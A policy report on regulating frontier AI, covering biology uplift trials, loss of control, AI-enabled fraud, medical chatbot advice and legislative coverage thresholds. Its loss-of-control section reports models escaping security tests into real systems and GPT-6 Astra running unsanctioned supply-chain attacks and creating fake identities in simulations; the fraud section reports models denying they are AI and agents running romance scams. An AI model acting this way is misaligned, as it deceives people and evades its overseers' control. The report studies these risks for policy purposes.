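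The trial was too small because the work proved harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Actual completion rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. It is therefore reasonable evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

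Models helped much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved problems, some with models and some with only the internet. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure compares odds (successes divided by failures).

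Hong and colleagues offer several explanations for such gaps between models' test scores and people's results in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. In one laboratory task, models often gave people incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Much of the work also depends on skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some people may have used the models badly, since 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who used models more did no better in the cell task. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

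Developers have run their own trials, mainly of planning on paper. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some the model and others only the internet. Experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic's 2026 trial of Mythos Preview involved 33 people and tested biologists with doctorates. Those with models scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, significantly higher than the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet, though the assessors did not consider even the best plan fully workable. These results suggest that newer models help trained people, at least on paper, but they are not independent evidence, because each company tested its own product and could choose the tasks.

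*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a larger trial of a newer model, using people without specialist knowledge. The trial compared a frontier model, before its release, with ordinary internet access. The researchers invited over 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams. They studied four kinds of threat (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) under three experimental conditions, so even this large recruitment drive produced an average of only 44 teams for each combination.

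Active Site's participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for frontier models. A regulator would need newer trials that include people with some training, who may need less help to become dangerous. The regulator could measure how many participants finish the tasks, how far the others get and how often participants follow wrong advice. Uplift trials usually remove a model's safeguards, so separate tests would be needed to check whether a determined user can get past them.

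### Loss of control and automated AI research

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of its developer or user and people cannot readily stop it. For example, it might obtain access that nobody gave it, hide what it is doing or copy itself to other computers. One of the dangers California's SB 53 covers is a model evading the control of its developer or user. Lawmakers have good reason to treat this separately from misuse, because account checks and refusals are meant to stop a person who asks for something harmful and do little when the model takes a harmful step that nobody requested.

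Some of this has already happened on a small scale. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer of 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-known case. Most of the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys, so a model evidently doesn't need extraordinary skill to get out of a test.

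AISI has tried to measure the tendency directly. In 29.2% of one set of simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, inserting malicious code into programs that other people would use. It also created fake identities, but it touched no real systems (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI chose the scenarios, so the rate may differ in ordinary tasks. But a regulator could run the same scenarios on each new model to see whether the rate changes. It would have to keep the scenarios secret, or developers could train their models to pass.

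Automated AI research, in which models design, train and test new models, is a less direct danger. Most of this work takes place inside companies, out of public view. ARI would cover it like any other risk and would also require special disclosures, for three reasons. First, automation could speed up progress in every other dangerous area until the rules fell behind. Second, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so a government that waits will have less oversight left to measure. Third, researchers disagree about whether AI that improves AI would lead to runaway progress or stall, and companies hold the evidence that could settle the question and have an incentive to keep it private.

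Hacking skill gives some idea of how fast rules could fall behind. AISI measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long human experts would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months at 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. At the faster pace, a regulator that updated its standards once a year would find that models could handle tasks

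2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

times as long as when it last looked. Automated research could shorten the doubling time further.

ARI wants developers to report figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous research and the share of the models' work that a person examines. Estimates of how many hours of human research the models replace would only supplement these figures, because developers make the estimates themselves. Suppose a company's models submit 10,000 code changes a day, and 20 engineers each check 100 of them. The engineers examine 20% of the changes, but in an eight-hour day they have less than five minutes for each one. ARI would therefore also ask whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge the work, and whether they can step in before anyone uses it.

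None of these figures measures danger directly, since a company could automate most of its research and still supervise it well. They are therefore better suited to deciding when a regulator should ask questions than when a company must stop. California's proposed moratorium on self-improving AI goes further, and to enforce it the state would need to define how much automation counts as self-improvement, on which there is no agreement.

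### Turning an uplift result into a trigger

ARI would have developers define the point at which they must act in terms of a model's behaviour or test results. This is harder than it sounds, as Active Site's trial can illustrate. Imagine a law that requires extra safeguards for any model that at least doubles the rate at which novices complete a set of laboratory tasks, compared with novices who have only the internet. The law could treat uncertainty in three ways, and the answer depends on which it chooses:

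| When the duties apply | Core laboratory tasks: 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Typical laboratory task: 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Computer tasks: odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is at least 2 | No | No | Yes |
| The whole interval is above 2 | No | No | Yes |
| The interval does not rule out 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Converting the odds ratio in the last column to a ratio of success rates would lower the bottom of its interval to about 2.4, so the answers would stay the same. They would change if the law counted only laboratory work.

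The middle rule rewards small trials, because a developer that tests only a handful of people will get a very wide interval whose lower end will almost never be above 2. The last rule puts the burden on the developer, which has to run a trial large enough to rule out a doubling. OpenAI took this approach when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches that level if it can produce working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. AISI later said that its Zero Energy results supported the rating.

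Ruling something out is much cheaper for hacking than for biology. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000 at the median price. For a laboratory trial, a standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling:

n ≈ 7.85 × [(1 − p₀)/p₀ + (1 − p₁)/p₁] ÷ [ln(2 ÷ R)]²

Here p₀ is the success rate with only the internet, p₁ is the rate with the model, and R is p₁ divided by p₀. If p₀ is 6.6%, as in Active Site's trial, and the model makes no difference, each group needs about 460 people, six times as many as Active Site's groups had. If the model really multiplies success by 1.42, each group needs about 1,600. Nobody is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial with 3,200 beginners for every new model.

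Developers could make the trial smaller by choosing an easier task, but then the threshold might become impossible to meet. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. Even if everyone with a model had succeeded, the ratio of success rates would have been only 1.81, so no model could have met a threshold of 2. A law would have to specify the task and the kind of participant as well as the threshold.

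It would also need a reason for choosing 2. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future trial like Active Site's found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. That is informed guesswork, but it shows that uplift in a trial and risk to the public are different quantities. Someone still has to decide how much extra risk is too much, and a legislature is better placed to do that than a testing team.

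The regulator could use a quick test to impose duties provisionally and a slower one to lift them. If a model greatly improved novices' scores on computer tasks, its developer would have to strengthen safeguards immediately, but could have them relaxed by showing in a laboratory trial that the improvement did not carry over to lab work. Under this rule, if both tests had used the same mid-2025 models, the computer tasks would have triggered the duties, and Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind, would have been too small to lift them.

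## Covering fraud and dangerous medical advice

Fraud and bad medical advice usually harm people one at a time, and ARI left both off its list of risks. One argument for having a frontier regulator cover them anyway is that the same few companies build the models involved, and only those companies can change how a model behaves. But a regulator that took on every scam and wrong diagnosis would have less time for catastrophes, and other agencies have dealt with fraud and medicine for decades. Whether a frontier regulator should cover these harms depends largely on how much of the harm a change to the model would prevent.

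### How much fraud involves AI

In 2025, Americans sent the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center more than 1 million complaints, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026). For the first time, the FBI also counted the complaints that mentioned AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) puts these at 22,364, with losses of $893 million. The share varies by type of scam, going by the totals that the FBI published separately:

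| Type of scam | All reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email (posing as a boss or supplier) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

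The 4% could be too low or too high. The FBI thinks many victims do not realise AI was involved, but a victim may also mention AI because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program, a scam that needs no AI. Some people who lost money to an AI-written message would also have fallen for one written by a person. The FBI's figure therefore counts complaints in which AI came up, and nobody has a good estimate of the losses AI caused.

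The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports for 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. Its database includes reports from the FBI, so its total overlaps with the FBI's. In *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), its testimony to Congress, the FTC estimated that losses in 2024 could be as high as $195.9 billion when unreported fraud is included.

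The Consumer Federation of America made a similar adjustment for 2025 and estimated total losses at $148.2 billion and losses to AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The AI figure appears to be the FBI's $893 million multiplied by about seven, the same factor used for all fraud. If so, it provides no information about AI's share of fraud beyond what the FBI already had.

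Payment fraud in Britain cost £659.5 million in the first half of 2026, up 8% on a year earlier, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from authorised payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, rose 22% to £316 million.

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from the banking association UK Finance sorts these losses by type of scam, which gives some indirect evidence about AI. In 2025, losses to criminals posing as a company's chief executive fell to £5.6 million, the lowest since 2021, and losses to those posing as police or bank staff were the lowest since 2020, even though voice cloning should be most useful for impersonation. Investment and romance scams, which depend on long conversations, reached record levels. This pattern would make sense if AI mostly helped criminals hold conversations, but there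 are other explanations. Banks now check that the name on an account matches the intended recipient, which mainly stops impersonators, and victims of long scams may take years to realise what happened and report it.

### Experiments with AI-written scams

Researchers can measure more directly what a model adds. In the newest experiment, *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write phishing emails (messages that trick people into opening a harmful link or giving up information) to 180 American workers. They gave the model four levels of detail about recipients, from only the name of the workplace up to the recipient's job, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Each extra level raised by 28% the odds that people said they would click, so the odds were roughly twice as high at the highest level as at the lowest (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). But everyone knew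 the emails were fake, and people who say they would click may not do so in practice. Wrong or vague details also made people more suspicious.

A field experiment offers stronger evidence, because the emails arrived in real inboxes. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues searched the web for information about some 7,700 people and had language models use it to write phishing emails to them. Personalised emails were clicked at 2.74 times the rate of traditional phishing emails. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, adds that such emails cost next to nothing to produce.

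People may also find the AI's messages harder to spot. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants judged a mix of harmless and malicious emails without knowing that the study was about AI. They found AI-written phishing less suspicious than phishing emails that criminals had sent, and on average less suspicious than the harmless emails.

Romance scams take much longer than a single email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent that imitated human texting. They trusted the agent more, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. That is about ten people against four, too few to measure the gap precisely, but the agent clearly could pass as human for a week.

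Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them trafficked into forced labour. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked only on finding victims and winning their trust through text messages, which a model could do. Many gangs already use models for parts of this work.

An older experiment suggests why criminals would switch. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), which first appeared in December 2024, divided 101 people into four groups. Of those who got ordinary phishing emails, 12% clicked, compared with 54% for emails by human experts and 54% for emails that a model researched and wrote alone. Because the model was much cheaper than the experts, the researchers estimated it could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They also found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could help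 detect phishing, correctly classifying 97.25% of 381 emails as phishing or genuine, with no false alarms.

Gressel and colleagues ran romance-scam conversations through three popular content filters, which caught none of them because each message looked like ordinary friendly chat. A rule requiring models to refuse to help with fraud would therefore miss most of these scams. But the researchers also found that models from all the major vendors would deny being AI, even when directly asked. Developers could change this behavior, and a regulator could test whether they had.

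### Medical advice

Chatbots now do well on medical examinations, but patients' questions are unlike those in examinations. In a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford and published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults a description of a medical problem. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

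| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details, and the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Active Site's biology trial found a similar gap between models' scores and people's results. All three models are now old, though, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information.

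OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York soon tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that changed details such as the patient's sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a dangerous complication of diabetes it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two. The researchers wrote the cases and chose many that were hard to classify, so the error rate for ordinary users could be much lower.

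Doctors have documented only a few injuries linked to chatbot advice in detail. In 2025, a team in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not check what the chatbot had told him. A Swiss case report from 2024 describes a man who had a brief, stroke-like attack and delayed going to hospital after asking ChatGPT about his symptoms. Such reports show that these injuries happen, but they cannot be used to estimate how often.

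The best evidence of benefit comes from health workers rather than patients. OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 visits in 2025. Clinicians whose software included an AI model to check their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. However, OpenAI sells the model, and trained clinicians decided whether to act on its advice. For patients using a chatbot on their own, the benefit also depends on what they would otherwise do. A mediocre chatbot may be much better than nothing for someone who cannot afford a doctor, but it may harm someone who would otherwise have gone to hospital.

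### The test in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that Representative Obernolte introduced, defines catastrophic risk narrowly enough to exclude nearly all of this. A risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must meet all of these conditions:

- The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of the model, would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property.
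- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property.

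Fraud can qualify because the bill counts theft "by false pretense", which means getting people to hand over property by lying to them. But the model has to act without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal has a model write the emails and then runs the scam personally, the losses do not count, however large. They might count if an AI agent finds the victims, wins their trust and takes their money by itself.

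Even then, the agent would have to steal more than $1 billion in a single incident. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints was about $40,000, so passing that threshold would take about 25,000 such victims. The losses in all of those complaints for 2025 add up to less than $1 billion. The bill's definitions also do not settle whether thousands of separate thefts by one agent would count as a single incident, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

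Medical advice fails the test more completely. Suppose people ask a chatbot 100 million health questions a week, and one answer in 10 million leads to a serious injury. The injury rate is invented, but the number of questions is realistic, since OpenAI reported in January 2026 that over 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 serious injuries a week

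10 × 52 = 520 serious injuries a year

The total would pass 50 in the sixth week. But each injury happens to a different person at a different time, so even a full year of injuries would include no qualifying incident. If a faulty update injured 60 people in one afternoon, that would not qualify either, because the bill's list of things a model might do does not include giving bad medical advice.

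Congress could change this by counting a series of injuries with a common cause as one incident and adding harmful advice to the list. The example would then qualify within six weeks. Any very popular product with a tiny error rate would probably qualify too, even if it prevented more injuries than it caused. If one answer in 5 million sent somebody to hospital in time to avoid a serious injury, the same chatbot would prevent 1,040 injuries a year while causing 520. The bill requires verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, but measuring the benefits of medical advice takes clinical trials, and running those requires different skills from testing whether a model can break into a network.

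Testing before release would not find an error this rare either. By a standard statistical rule, a tester would have to check about 30 million answers and find no injuries to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10 million. Users would ask that many questions in about two days. Evidence on rare injuries therefore has to come from hospitals, patients and developers after release.

### One regulator, existing agencies or shared reports

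A single regulator with a wide remit could make a rule once and apply it to every major developer. Ritchie compares regulating both models and their use to road safety, where some rules cover how people drive and others require every car to have seatbelts. Requiring models to identify themselves as AI would be a good rule of the seatbelt kind, since it would help against romance scams, fake investment advisers and fake doctors. A wide remit would also give the regulator a lot of practice at investigating real harm, whereas a body that only handles catastrophes may wait years for its first case.

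The main drawback is the number of cases. If officials spent one hour on each of the 22,364 AI-related complaints to the FBI, and each official worked 1,600 hours a year, the regulator would need 14 people just for a first reading. The true number of cases is probably much higher. Fraud victims and injured patients would also, understandably, press their representatives for action, while a pandemic that hasn't happened has no victims to do the same. Over time, the regulator would tend to shift staff and money towards everyday cases and away from the extreme risks Congress would have created it mainly to address.

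Existing agencies have much of the necessary authority and experience. In the 2025 financial year, the FTC brought 40 cases over fraud and other consumer harms and obtained over $1.8 billion in redress for consumers. It admits that civil lawsuits do not always deter foreign criminals, so it also pursues American companies that help them. In 2025, a payment processor agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims that it had helped foreign technical-support scammers reach American customers. The FTC could try the same approach with a developer that kept serving accounts it knew belonged to scammers.

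Financial regulators can act at the point of payment. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse many victims of authorised payment fraud, usually up to £85,000. Banks and other payment firms returned 65% of all such losses in the first half of 2026. UK Finance complains that banks pay while technology companies profit from scams on their platforms. In that period, 58% of cases began there. Banks have a financial interest in sharing the cost, but their complaint is fair, and it applies to AI developers too.

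The regulatory gap is larger for medical advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people still use it to decide whether to go to hospital. Congress or the FDA would have to decide whether a widely used health chatbot is a medical device even if its maker disclaims those uses.

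The FDA and FTC would also need help with the models themselves. A frontier regulator could, for example, repeat the Mount Sinai test on each new version of a chatbot and send the FDA the results. It would need legal permission to share confidential information, and enough staff that requests from other agencies did not always come last. It would also need a firm duty to help, because without one it could easily fail to find time for this work, despite good intentions.

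Shared reporting is the cheapest of the three options, and the FTC's Consumer Sentinel database is a good example to follow. It collects fraud reports from nearly 180 sources, including the FBI, Microsoft and state attorneys general, and more than 2,000 law enforcement users can search them. Agencies could add a few standard questions about which AI model was involved, what it did and whether a person was directing it. A frontier AI regulator could then notice that hundreds of small losses had come from the same agent, or that injuries had risen after a particular update.

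Reporting does not prevent harm by itself, however, and most incidents go unreported. The FTC cites research finding that only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private group that handles complaints about businesses. Many victims would not know which model was involved, or that one was involved at all. Developers have records of conversations that could fill some of these gaps, but people tell chatbots intimate things about their health, so a law would have to limit what companies could share.

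The evidence favours leaving most fraud and medical cases with existing agencies and linking those agencies to the frontier regulator through shared reports and a duty to give technical help. The frontier regulator would still need authority over model behaviour that only a developer can change, such as a model denying that it is an AI, and over fraud that a model commits without human direction. If an AI agent stole from thousands of people, the FBI and the banks could trace the money while the frontier regulator found out why the model did it and whether other copies were still running.

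## Deciding which developers and models are covered

A developer needs to know before it starts a training run whether a law applies, and a regulator has to be able to check. Lawmakers have tried three tests: how much computation went into training a model, how much money the company earns or spends, and what the model can do. Only the capability test measures danger directly, but it is the hardest to write into a statute. Most laws and bills therefore use computation to identify frontier models, and revenue or spending to decide which companies have the heavier duties.

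### Training computation

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. California's law, the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint all use 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold.

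A company can estimate this number months in advance, which is the main attraction. The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of less computation. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has published enough about Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, to apply the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D. The model uses 32 billion of its parameters at a time, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion fragments of text:

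6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Kimi K2 was among the best open-weight models of its time, yet its training compute was under a third of the EU's threshold and 3% of the American one.

A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives the small model much of the large one's skill. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification, but it doesn't clearly count the computation that went into the large model. The EU's count includes computation used to generate artificial training data, which closes part of this gap.

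### Revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, sorts developers that have passed the computation test by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A company has to meet both money tests to enter a tier, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
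| Any frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verifier |

The audit for large developers checks only whether a company follows its own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) points out that only very large developers would have a verifier judge whether their safety practices are adequate.

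ARI would have a single tier. It would cover any company that has trained or started training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models. It would have no revenue test.

A fourth proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), uses dollar thresholds for both of its coverage tests. The bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), training must have cost over $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

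The amount of computation that a dollar threshold corresponds to changes with the price of computing. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour (an invented price) and the chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the price per operation halved, the same $100 million would buy 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law would no longer cover a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵.

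The revenue test also fits new models poorly, since a model released this spring earned nothing last year. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, describes the requirement as $500 million in "related revenue". If that includes revenue from earlier versions of the same product, the big companies are covered from the first day. Otherwise, a new model could fall outside the law during the months when people know least about it.

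### Measured capability

The White House's voluntary framework for evaluating models already uses a version of the third test. It measures their "advanced cyber capabilities", according to Rep. Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

Defining covered models by capability is awkward because somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. The developer usually runs the first tests, and a half-hearted test will keep a dangerous model out of scope. Testing for hacking ability is also far cheaper than testing for biological capabilities. ARI wants the regulator to adopt a capability-based definition, with CAISI's help, once a workable one exists.

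Until then, a law could let test results add models but not remove them. A small model that broke into a hardened network during testing would be covered, and a large model would stay covered even if it scored poorly. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold works roughly this way.

### Four companies under the same rules

The companies below, all invented except the first, illustrate the differences. Suppose the first three have each trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the fourth, which is Chinese, has published the parameters of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The money figures are 36-month totals.

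| Company | FRONTIER Act (July) | ARI's blueprint | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of Anthropic's size | Very large tier | Covered | Covered, for systems it offers to others | Covered |
| Start-up: $60 million revenue, $1.2 billion spending | Large tier | Covered if it spent $100 million on training in the past year | Not covered | Covered if it offers the model in the EU |
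| Laboratory: no revenue, $2 billion spending | Neither tier | Covered on the same condition | Not covered | Mostly outside until it offers a model |
| Open-weight developer: $300 million revenue, $1.5 billion spending | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it offers the model in the EU |

The start-up falls in the large tier by $10 million of revenue, while the laboratory, which spends far more, stays out because it sells nothing. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* identified the same gap in the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, and cited Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence as a real laboratory that could be exempt because of it.

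The laboratory would still have to report serious incidents and publish a report if it released a model. The Commerce Secretary could also halt its work in an emergency, because that power covers any frontier developer's development and internal use of a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. But only large developers have to register or submit summaries of the risks from internal use, so the Secretary could have little information for deciding whether to stop the laboratory.

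The revenue test has no clear purpose. The spending test already spares small companies, and anyone who can find $1 billion for AI can afford to write a safety framework. In practice the revenue test mostly exempts rich laboratories that have no product, which are also the ones outsiders know least about. Removing the test would end this exemption. The bill does count the revenue of affiliates, which would catch some laboratories with wealthy owners, but its definition of an affiliate mentions only companies linked "through an intermediary". A laboratory owned directly by a large company might therefore argue that it has no affiliates.

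The fourth company fails the computation test, so its finances don't matter. If it trained its next model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be in the large tier, at least as the bill is written, because the bill applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce".

No rival proposal has yet put better definitions into legislative language. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep stricter laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that no bill text had been released. The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. Schiff has called for monitors in every AI company, which, taken literally, would include thousands of businesses that have never trained a frontier model.

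### Who can change the thresholds

Any number in a statute will go out of date, so most of the proposals let somebody change it. The FRONTIER Act gives this job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must review the thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary is supposed to set them at the level that best captures the developers and models that pose catastrophic risk, accounting for advances in efficiency, but the July text allows only increases.

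This could easily go wrong. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of skill halves every eight months, which is roughly what Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024. Two years later, a model as capable as one that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need only

10²⁶ ÷ 2^(24 ÷ 8) = 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An Under Secretary would have to cut the threshold by seven-eighths to keep covering models with that level of skill, but the bill doesn't allow any cuts. Raising the threshold can also be useful, because many unremarkable models will pass 10²⁶ as chips get cheaper, and a regulator that had to read a report on each would waste a lot of time.

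Other texts have different procedures for updating their definitions. The European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction, subject to objections from the European Parliament or member governments. ARI would have the regulator adjust its threshold on a fixed cycle. Homeland Security would update the Kill Switch Act's definitions every year through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Congress has moved slowly on AI bills, so this could take a long time.

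The one-way rule reflects a reasonable worry that an agency able to lower its own threshold could extend its power to companies Congress never meant to regulate. Congress could address this by setting a minimum, say 10²⁵ FLOP, below which officials could not lower the threshold without new legislation. The agency could then respond to gains in efficiency without regulating every university laboratory.

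### Models used only inside the company

Coverage depends a good deal on the definition of "deploy." The FRONTIER Act defines it as making a model available to a third party for purposes other than mainly developing or evaluating it. A developer in the lowest tier can therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing anything about it. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, and must send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks, normally every three months. ARI defines deployment to include internal use, because a model can reach a dangerous level of capability inside the company before the public has access to it.

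The Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, lists the Hugging Face break-in among the problems the bill addresses. But as Broadband Breakfast points out, that attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill would probably not have applied. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under the FRONTIER Act, which counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, with no exception for tests.

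Rules that cover internal use need to define when it starts. Engineers try out half-trained models every day, and a full risk assessment each time would achieve very little. A better starting point might be when a model gets access to live company systems or the internet, since most of the incidents of 2026 required such access.

### Covering the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would avoid some of these problems by regulating companies according to what they spend. It would cover the laboratory with no revenue and the smaller models of large developers. The FRONTIER Act largely misses those smaller models because, although its upper tiers depend on the size of the company, it requires the safety framework to apply only to models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

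A threshold based on spending alone would cover too many companies, though. A carmaker can spend $1 billion on software for self-driving cars without building anything that could help someone make a virus. The law also needs a criterion tied to general-purpose models, and training computation is the most practical one available. Congress could use computation only to identify which companies are covered, then apply the duties to everything those companies develop. A developer could then avoid the duties only by keeping all of its models under the threshold.

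The rules would still not cover cheap, capable models from companies that have never made a large model, and many of these models are likely to be open-weight and foreign.

### Foreign open-weight models

How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months. Developers also have unreleased models, so the gap to the true frontier is larger.

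Lieu told CNBC in August that the Kill Switch Act would not cover open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem", since the original company can't fix copies that people have downloaded. He didn't rule out adding them to the bill's alert system later.

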